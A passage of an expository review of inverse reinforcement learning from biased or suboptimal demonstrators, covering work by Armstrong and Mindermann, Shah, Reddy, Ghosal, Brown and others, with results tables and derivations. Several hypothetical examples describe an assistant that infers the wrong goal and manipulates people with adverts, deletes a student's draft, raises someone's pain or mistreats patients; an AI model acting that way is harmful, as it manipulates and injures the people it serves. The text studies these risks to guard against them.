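An observer with the right model of how people choose can still be wrong about which options they considered, as with the traveller who never thought of borrowing a bicycle. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a shopper who overlooks a cheaper, larger pack of peanuts seems to the observer to like flashy packaging and high prices.

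Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path from one random list, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it had come from another. Regret is how much lower the robot's return was than that of a robot that knew the person's real list, so it is negative if the wrong list happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Did the person have the best path? | Average regret |
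|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two averages cancel exactly. If the person would pick the same path from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. They are equally likely here because the lists are drawn at random. If people mostly overlook options that the robot knows about, and rarely the reverse, the harm does not cancel.

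The median regret was zero in every row, but a few extreme cases, the largest with a regret of 24.7, make the last row much worse. In these cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot's list included that path but not the worse one the person had rejected, and every other path on the list was shorter and crossed less lava. The person's choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

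Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options when in doubt, so that the list is more likely to include what the person rejected. But a longer list can also lead to errors. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot inferred a badly wrong reward from the person's long walk through lava, with a regret of 0.666.

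## Telling a mistake from a different goal

The methods described so far require someone to decide in advance what kinds of mistakes the demonstrator might make. An observer could skip that step by learning how a person plans from the same behavior used to infer what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work, but the behavior fits equally well with a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributed the delay to steep discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student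 could write it again.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their planner p is the rule that turns a reward R into a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner is compatible with both. The proof is to pick the planner that produces π regardless of the reward. So behaviour alone rules out no reward at all, even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. These are five of the pairs that fit the commuter who always takes the direct walk:

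| Planner | Reward | What an assistant with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the route with the highest return | −1 per move, 10 for arriving | Help the commuter reach the Office quickly |
| Picks the route with the lowest return | 1 per move, −10 for arriving | Keep the commuter walking and away from the Office |
| Takes the direct walk whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters |
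| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step of the usual walk, otherwise 0 | Preserve the usual walk even if a better path opens |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step of the usual walk, otherwise 0 | Steer the commuter off the usual walk |

A pair like the one in the second row exists for every planner. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a perfect minimiser of −R behaves exactly like a perfect maximiser of R. This holds on every map, so watching the commuter in more cities cannot distinguish the two, although it can reduce the ambiguity from shaping.

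Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that the possible harm is large. Whatever an assistant does, its loss under at least one of the rewards that remain possible is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

An assistant can also cause the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Suppose it shows someone manipulative adverts and they buy the product. The purchase is consistent both with them wanting the product and with the adverts pushing them into a mistake. An assistant that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may find it worthwhile to push people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

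### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Given a program for the simplest compatible pair, a little extra code can produce the policy by running the pair's planner on its reward. A little more code turns the policy into any of the pairs in the last three rows of the table, so those three pairs are always close to the minimum length. If the minimum is 1,000,000 bits, the extra code takes at most 50, and the real pair takes 1,010,000 because it includes the details of the person's biases, then a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit favours each of the three over the real pair by a factor of at least 2⁹⁹⁵⁰. Reversing the signs of both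 the planner and the reward in the real pair also takes only a few bits, so simplicity is little help in telling whether the person wants R or its opposite.

The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and the argument requires one in which these operations are short, which seems a mild requirement. The claim that the real pair is much longer than the minimum is a bigger gap. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it in three ways.

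One is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include the size of many such effects. But these effects are also part of the person's behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour must include them. If the shortest such program works out what the person wants and then plans for it imperfectly, the real pair could be the simplest. The pairs at the bottom of the table would then have to contain it and add to it, so a strict simplicity prior would reject them.

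They also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is only weak evidence that no such account exists, because physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and favoring simple theories has served them well.

The remaining argument is harder to answer. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear a counterargument. A shopper who pays more for chocolate after writing down a high number behaves the same whether we call the number's influence a bias or a taste. A program can reproduce the purchase without labeling the influence as one or the other, so adding the label makes the program longer unless the brain keeps goals and planning separate. A physical theory that predicted every event correctly would be useful regardless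 of what it treated as laws and what it treated as starting conditions, but an assistant needs to separate the planner from the reward because it is supposed to serve a person's goals and correct their errors.

Even if a brain cleanly separated its goals from its planning, an observer would still not know whether the quantities it tracked were rewards or costs. The brain might record hunger, tiredness and pain as costs and try to keep them low. The shortest program describing it would then be a minimiser, and an observer who mistook those costs for rewards would try to increase the person's hunger, tiredness and pain.

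Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time counts as well as length, a planner that ignores its reward is still about as fast as a program that just produces the behaviour. Measuring only the reward's simplicity favours the all-zero reward, and measuring only the planner's favours the one that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still allows pairs that combine two degenerate solutions, one in half of the states and another in the rest.

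Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much a few such assumptions would help. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a planner that minimises −R, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

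Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward and outputs a probability for each action. Because the network is differentiable, training can fit the planner to the behaviour with the rewards fixed, fit the rewards with the planner fixed, or fit both together.

In the variant with known rewards, the network learned how the person plans from 7,000 tasks whose rewards it was given, and the observer then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The second variant had no known rewards for the person's tasks. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 simulated tasks, then used the network to make an initial estimate of the rewards in 8,000 tasks performed by the biased person, and finally adjusted the network and the reward estimates together.

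The tasks were 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards. Six simulated people planned without noise. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), and one had a short planning horizon. Of the other two, the overconfident one overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident one underestimated it. Six more people used the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The group figures here are averages of individual results.

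| Observer's planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

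On average, both successful ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but much of the gain came from handling noise. For people without noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased person who still ends up at the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all an assistant needs in these grids. The clearest success was with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards scored about 99%, compared with 75% to 77% for the Boltzmann assumption. The variant without known rewards scored 76% to 77% on the same people, almost no better than the Boltzmann assumption.

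When the person really was optimal (bottom row), an exact planner scored 98%, while the two learned networks scored 87% and 89%. The exact planner also did well with people who were biased but not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues therefore judged that the loss from replacing exact planning with a network far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. They recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and existing knowledge of human biases, at least until differentiable planners improve. Their conclusion is less clear for noisy people, because the exact planner did badly with them and the study didn't include an exact planner that expected noise.

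The problem would be harder with real people. The method learned from thousands of complete policies and assumed that the same bias appeared in every task. Shah and colleagues call that assumption very strong, since people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

### Near-optimality as a tie-breaker

Without the near-optimal start, joint learning scored 2.6% for each of the twelve people. The identical scores suggest that the inferred reward hardly depended on the person, as if the network had found something like the planner that ignores its reward. Yet joint learning predicted people's actions better without the near-optimal start than with it. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions without that start and 64% with it.

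The assumption that people are nearly optimal has therefore come back as a regulariser, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Training starts at an optimal planner and tends to stop at a nearby one that fits, so it is unlikely to reach a planner as distant as one that minimises reward. This is a weaker assumption than exact optimality or Boltzmann rationality, because training can still move the planner away from optimality to fit the behaviour.

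But when two explanations fit equally well, the observer prefers the one with fewer mistakes. For example, the office worker with the confusing labels behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational worker who prefers coffee. An observer that starts with a Boltzmann planner therefore has no reason to consider the labels.

### Sensible actions under false beliefs

The worker with the confusing labels may be planning perfectly well with a false idea of what each button does. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) develop a method that assumes a person acts nearly optimally given their own beliefs about the dynamics, which may be wrong. The only change to the causal-entropy model is that Q_soft averages over the outcomes the person expects instead of the real ones.

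The method starts with training tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and searches for a single set of beliefs that makes the person's actions in all of them most probable. It can then hold those beliefs fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

One training task would not be enough, because the observer could explain any action by supposing the person believes it leads straight to the target, even if they keep walking away from it. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that a mistake looks like pressing the wrong button. This helped when the simulated person mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but not reliably when the mix-up varied from place to place.

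Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a 7 × 7 grid with a simulated person whose buttons were consistently scrambled. The standard causal-entropy method, which assumed that the person knew the real controls, failed to learn a useful reward. It recovered an accurate reward once it used the person's beliefs about the controls, learned from the training tasks. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the method that used the learned beliefs. They connect the rival method's weaker performance to the impossibility result of Armstrong and Mindermann.

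Their human study tested assistance, not reward inference. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. They tended to play as if gravity were weaker than it was, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. For each key press, the assistant estimated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action most likely to take it there. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less.

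This supports the method, but it doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. A player who knows the true speed of the game but reacts slowly might make the same errors. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help almost any player.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes a correct decision looks like a mistake because the observer lacks information the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. The records leave out blood pressure. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the reward for B is higher than the reward for A by log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient, and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. An assistant that maximized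 this inferred reward would give B to the patients who need A.

The records fit careless doctors as well as they fit careful doctors with incomplete notes. Benac and colleagues side with the doctors and ask how little missing information would be enough to make their actions look nearly optimal. Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded observations and freezes it. It then gives each trajectory n its own adjustments zₙ, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions:

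reward in trajectory n = shared reward + Σ (closeness of the state to region k) × zₙ(k, action)

Training looks for the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining actions. These adjustments stand in for whatever the person saw but do not identify it.

| Task | What the observer sees | Actions matched before | Actions matched after | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden cue | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
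| Navigation, two independent hidden cues | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care records | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care records | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation task, the matches are for the places where the hidden cue mattered. The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful information. When they added some barely predictive features to the intensive care data that had included only time, the size of the adjustments stayed almost the same, at 13.56, so the measure depends on more than the number of missing columns.

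The method fits the adjustments to each trajectory separately, and large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of actions, so the better match is not itself evidence that anything is missing. In the simulations, the researchers knew they had hidden something. The 5.63 that remains with the full intensive care record might reflect what doctors noticed at the bedside, or errors and disagreements between doctors. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal.

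### Evidence that separates the explanations

The office worker who gets tea 30% of the time might prefer coffee, or might like tea but be confused by the labels. Or the worker might like tea but avoid it when a light on the machine, which the observer didn't record, shows that the tea is stale. Three further observations would distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Fetching tea for a guest who insists on it | Choosing in a kitchen with clear labels and fresh tea | Asked which drink they like |
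|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers coffee | Brings tea | Takes coffee | Coffee |
| Confused by the labels | Brings coffee 7 times in 10 | Takes tea | Tea |
| Avoids stale tea | Brings tea | Takes tea | Tea, if fresh |

Fetching a drink for the guest is a task with a known reward, the kind of evidence that Reddy and colleagues and one variant of Shah and colleagues' method rely on. Because the goal is known, the observer can attribute the wrong drinks to error. Suppose the worker brings the wrong drink 70% of the time, whether the guest orders tea or coffee. If they make the same errors when choosing for themselves and end up with tea 30% of the time, they were trying to get tea every time. The observer has to know the guest's order and assume that the worker takes the same care over a guest's drink as over their own.

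The second kitchen is a new environment. Using several environments reduces the ambiguity from shaping and can also help the inferred reward transfer to new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the reward transfers if the transition probabilities differ enough between environments, even when the data do not fully identify it. Using several environments still cannot rule out a minimiser of −R. The second kitchen is useful because we assume that clear labels change the worker's mistakes but not their taste in drinks.

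Changing what a person knows can also help distinguish a mistake from a different goal. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations, though the rewards are exact opposites. If she knew Bob's cards, her choice would show which outcome she wanted, provided we assume she is trying to get it.

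The most direct approach is to ask people. On a seven-point scale, Lunar Lander players rated the statement that the game carried out their intended actions 2.75 on average without assistance and 5.25 with it. This is good evidence that the unassisted players had not wanted to crash. A question can also draw attention to something the person had neglected, as when the robot carrying coffee asks about the laptop. Merker and colleagues assume that answering changes the person's attention but not their reward, so they treat a change in the next demonstration as a correction rather than a new preference. However, answers are also behaviour and have their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values.

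Known limits of human cognition can narrow the list of possible planners before the observer sees any behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* considers only drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Its method reliably recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trajectories each, in scenes taken from real traffic. The researchers gave the method the reward and left inferring the reward and the biases together for future work.

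A more ambitious approach treats every bias as the best use of a limited brain, which would give the observer a general theory of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The observer also cannot use limits on computation to tell whether the reward is R or −R, because maximising R takes exactly as much computation as minimising −R.

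Evidence about how Alice makes decisions might show whether she is making a mistake or pursuing a different goal. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. Signals in a human brain have no labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each one represents.

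## Learning rewards from imperfect demonstrators

Among the remedies in earlier sections, the Boltzmann policy distribution represents habits, SC-AIRL represents changing foresight, and jointly learned planners are meant to capture whatever biases the data contain. The four approaches in this section rely less on psychology, and each replaces near-optimality with a different assumption. They measure how noisy each person is, estimate who is reliable, rank better attempts above worse ones, or limit how far each demonstrator can be from optimal.

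### Calibrating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measure β by telling a person which reward to pursue and finding the value of β that makes the person's choices most probable. They then keep that β fixed while inferring an unknown reward.

Calibration works well for the hurried office worker, whose β is 0.41. If the worker takes the same care over guests' orders, and the right drink is worth 1 more than the wrong one, the observer can estimate this β from those orders. The observer then correctly infers that the worker prefers tea by 1, not 0.41.

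Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with four tile colours, each with its own reward. They fitted β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, then inferred a new reward from five more. Their measure of regret is 0 if the inferred reward leads to the best behaviour and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random. For one simulated person, who was short-sighted and also overweighted the best moment of a trajectory, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the observer knew both biases exactly. The standard errors were around 0.1.

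The approach assumes that people are as careful in the calibration tasks as in the real one, and that their mistakes resemble random noise. Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β varied from one reward to another, and when the optimism was strong, no reward predicted the person's behaviour well. With extreme short-sightedness (γ = 0.1), the model fitted the behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the fit could not show which reward was correct.

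A single β also cannot correct a preference that the observer has inferred backwards. The person in the earlier example errs 5% of the time on one choice and 65% of the time on another, although the right option is worth 1 more in both. Calibration gives β = 0.62, which makes the inferred differences 4.76 and −1, so the second preference is still backwards.

Ghosal and colleagues also explain why a low guess for β is usually safer than a high one. If someone picks an option whose reward is 1 below the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β). This bound is 37% for β = 1 but only 0.7% for β = 5, so an observer who overestimates β can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake.

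The right β also depends on how people give feedback. Ghosal and colleagues gave seven people rewards to pursue and collected two kinds of feedback. For demonstrations, people steered across a slippery grid at six moves per second. For comparisons, they picked the better of two displayed paths, with no time limit. Calibrating β significantly improved what the observer learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

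In simulations, comparisons could reveal more than demonstrations even when β was the same for both. A very noisy demonstrator has a huge number of paths to choose from, most of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the observer can pick two paths that the candidate rewards rank differently.

### The same assumption in language-model training

For comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

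P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from. Developers commonly use the same formula to train language models from human comparisons. People choose between two answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Ghosal and colleagues note that work on learning from comparisons often leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

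A consistent error in the comparisons therefore has the same effect as one in demonstrations. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the reward model learns that the extra length adds log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to the reward. Hiring more raters with the same habit only makes this estimate more precise. Raters who check short answers carefully but skim long ones distort the learned reward in the same way as the tired shopper, whose rice seemed to be worth seven times as much as the honey.

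### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Calibration requires tasks with known rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to avoid this requirement by comparing several demonstrators. Their method, IRLEED, needs only the demonstrations and a record of who gave each one. It extends an earlier model of expertise by Beliaev and colleagues, in which a demonstrator could be noisy but not consistently wrong.

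In IRLEED, all demonstrators share the true reward weights θ, but demonstrator i acts on θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a personal error. Each also has a precision βᵢ. Their policy is

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a))

where Qᵢ is the Q_soft of the causal-entropy model, computed with the weights θ + bᵢ and the precision βᵢ.

IRLEED fits these quantities together by maximum likelihood. For each demonstrator, let mᵢ be the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. The personal error bᵢ moves along βᵢmᵢ, while θ moves along the sum of βᵢmᵢ over all demonstrators, so precise demonstrators influence θ more. The precision βᵢ rises if the demonstrator scores higher than predicted on the reward they seem to pursue, and falls if they score lower.

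A bias that everyone shares can become part of θ, because adding any vector c to θ and subtracting it from every bᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises the likelihood. A fit could even set the shared reward to zero and give each person a separate one. To discourage this, the neural-network version of IRLEED penalises large personal errors.

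The penalty keeps the estimated personal errors small, but it cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If the data determine θ + bᵢ exactly for each person, the θ that minimises the sum of the squared personal errors is the average of these values, which equals the true weights plus the average true error. If three workers really prefer tea by 1 but act as if the difference were 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, the average is 1, which is correct. If confusing labels make all three act as if the difference were −0.85, the average is −0.85 and the estimated personal errors are zero. The method therefore assumes that people's errors average to zero, rather than that each person is near-optimal.

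The main gridworld test satisfies this assumption, because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the errors at random with an average of zero. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than the maximum-entropy method's over 121 combinations of noise and error, with five demonstrators each. In Lunar Lander, they simulated pilots who were both noisy and biased. The average pilot earned 46% of the best pilot's return. IQ-Learn, which IRLEED builds on, earned 68%, and IRLEED earned 128%. When the pilots were already precise and accurate, the two methods performed about equally well.

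The evidence from human demonstrators is less informative. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained agent and of skilled human players in two Atari games. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Q*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. But the human recordings were browser screenshots whose colours and timing differed from those of the agent's recordings, so IRLEED may have scored higher because it handled this mismatch rather than because it corrected human errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked whether the recovered rewards were correct only in the gridworld.

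### Learning from rankings

People who perform a task badly may still recognise a better attempt. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) use this ability in T-REX, a method described in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX takes a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns a reward function that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher totals, using the Bradley–Terry formula for each pair. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise this reward. To get enough training data from a few trajectories, T-REX mostly compares short clips from them.

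A ranking shows the direction of improvement even when all the attempts are poor. In the 20-step task from earlier, fitting the maximum-entropy model to a demonstrator who averaged 6 right steps gave a weight of −0.85 for each right step. If someone ranks an attempt with 8 right steps above one with 4, only a positive weight is consistent with that ranking, and the best plan under any positive weight is to get all 20 steps right.

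Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 trajectories per game from a partly trained agent, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored zero, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800, by repeating a trick that never appeared in the demonstrations. The learned reward correlated poorly with the true score in that game, so outperforming the demonstrator does not show that the learned reward is correct.

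Trained on recordings of novice players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three of five games. In another test, online workers ranked the agent's attempts by watching pairs of videos. They agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

T-REX thus assumes that whoever ranks the attempts judges them well. Most of these tests ranked attempts by their true scores, which nobody has when the reward is unknown. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learning agent's later attempts above its earlier ones. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of their simulated walking tasks, but it would fail for someone whose attempts get worse as they tire.

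#### Making rankings with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator's policy. It then runs the clone with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones, ranks the less noisy trajectories above the noisier ones, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes performance worse.

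D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong, when the demonstrations came from partly trained agents. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. The D-REX results are the best of three training runs.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that a learner is sure to outperform the demonstrator if

demonstrator's suboptimality gap > feature mismatch + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

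The feature mismatch is the largest difference in any feature total between the learner's policy and the optimal one. The reward error is the largest error in any state. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 contributes 1 to the right-hand side. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, which leaves more room for improvement. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that noise will produce an accurate reward.

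A problem with using noise is that it disrupts good and bad habits equally. In the 20-step task, suppose someone always gets the first 19 steps right and the last one wrong. If a random action replaces the person's usual one with probability η, each usual action, including the final mistake, still happens with probability 1 − η/2. All 20 become rarer at the same rate as the noise increases, so a learned reward that can differ between steps will be as high for the final mistake as for each of the 19 right actions. This happens even though both of D-REX's assumptions hold, since the person is far better than random and noise makes their performance worse.

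Noise improves performance for the worker with the confusing labels. They get the tea they want 30% of the time, and fully random choices would raise this to 50%. D-REX would still rank the worker's own behaviour highest and learn that coffee is better.

#### Later work on noise

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) models how performance changes with the amount of noise, instead of using only the order of the trajectories. The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true one, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. Policies trained on it improved on the demonstration by about 200%, and a table-tennis robot significantly outperformed the person who taught it.

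A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) pointed out that the damage from random noise depends on whether it hits an important moment, and that noisy copies may cover only some of the ways to perform badly. They replaced the noise with more systematic ways of making a policy worse, and recovered the reward as well as before or better.

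*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) dropped the assumption that noise steadily reduces performance, which it says may not hold in more complex tasks. Its method infers different levels of expertise from mixed demonstrations. It also avoids fixing the reward after learning it once, because a policy trained on a fixed reward can reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

### Bounding each demonstrator's suboptimality

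The remaining approach requires only a limit on how much people's mistakes reduce their reward, not a description of how they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the observer watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper bound on how far each weaker expert falls short. They keep every reward consistent with this information instead of choosing a single best fit.

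Suppose an expert always takes tea, and a colleague always takes coffee but is known to lose at most 0.5 in reward by doing so. The observer learns from the expert that tea is at least as good as coffee, and from the colleague that it is better by at most 0.5. The observer would learn nothing more from a colleague who also took tea, or from one whose loss had only a very loose bound.

Poiani and colleagues prove that each weaker expert adds linear constraints on the reward. They also show that collecting this information can take many samples, since in the worst case the number required grows as the weaker experts' actions become rarer. Their results are theoretical and still depend on having one optimal expert.

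Kim and colleagues, whose simulated travellers each knew about one portal, removed that requirement. For each demonstrator k, let dᵏ(s, a) be the discounted share of time they spend taking action a in state s. Their average reward per step is r · dᵏ, the sum of r(s, a)dᵏ(s, a) over all states and actions. A reward r is feasible if

(best achievable average reward) − r · dᵏ ≤ εᵏ for every demonstrator k

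where εᵏ is the declared limit on demonstrator k's suboptimality gap. The best achievable reward depends on r, so Kim and colleagues introduce an unknown value v(s) for each state and rewrite the condition as

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (expected v(s′)), for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) · (expected v at the start) − r · dᵏ ≤ εᵏ, for every demonstrator k

The first line ensures that v is at least the optimal value, so the second line can hold only if the demonstrator is within εᵏ of optimal. Both constraints are linear in r and v, so a standard solver can search the feasible rewards.

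#### Three trainees

Flawed demonstrators can be enough for learning a reward. Suppose three trainees face the same three choices equally often, and each gets one wrong, a different one for each trainee. For each choice, the right action is worth 1/3 more than the wrong one. The observer knows that the sizes of these three differences add up to 1, but not what each difference is or which actions are right. Each trainee loses 1/3 on a third of their choices, so their average loss is 1/9 per choice.

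If the observer sets ε to 1/9 for everyone, only the true reward remains. Reversing any of the three differences would make at least one trainee lose more than 1/9, so all three must favour the right action. None can exceed 1/3, because the trainee who gets that choice wrong would then lose more than 1/9. Since the sizes add up to 1, each difference must be exactly 1/3.

Ten more trainees who all make the first mistake would not change this result, because they only repeat an existing constraint. But the maximum-entropy model would now be fitted to data with the wrong action in 11 of 13 cases. With β = 1, it would infer that the wrong action is better by log(11/2) = 1.70.

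In this example, the fixed total rules out a reward that makes every action equally good. Kim and colleagues fix the scale differently, by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. This still allows a reward that is the same everywhere. They therefore pick the feasible reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a policy known to be bad. This average includes every demonstrator, so a common mistake can still influence their choice. If the observer also knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some margin, they can add that as another linear constraint.

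#### What the theorems guarantee

Kim and colleagues assume that no εᵏ is small enough to exclude a reward they want to recover. Adding a demonstrator then never enlarges the feasible set. It always shrinks the set if the new εᵏ is below the share of time the demonstrator spends on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen.

They give two recovery guarantees, both about the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any feasible reward. By the first, this loss is at most

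‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d* describes the optimal behaviour, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour, and ε is the same weighted average of their limits. The first term adds up the absolute differences between d and d*. This is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. It says little about the trainees, because every mixture of them is wrong on a third of choices.

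The second guarantee can apply even if nobody is close to optimal. A reward is wrong if optimal behaviour under it would lose more than δ. For each wrong reward, the guarantee needs a demonstrator whose loss under some correct reward is within δ of their limit. Moving from that correct reward to the wrong one must also favour optimal behaviour over that demonstrator. The demonstrator then exceeds their limit under the wrong reward, which rules it out. If every wrong reward is ruled out this way, optimal behaviour loses at most δ under any feasible reward. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but their limits have to be nearly exact.

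#### Where other methods keep a constant error

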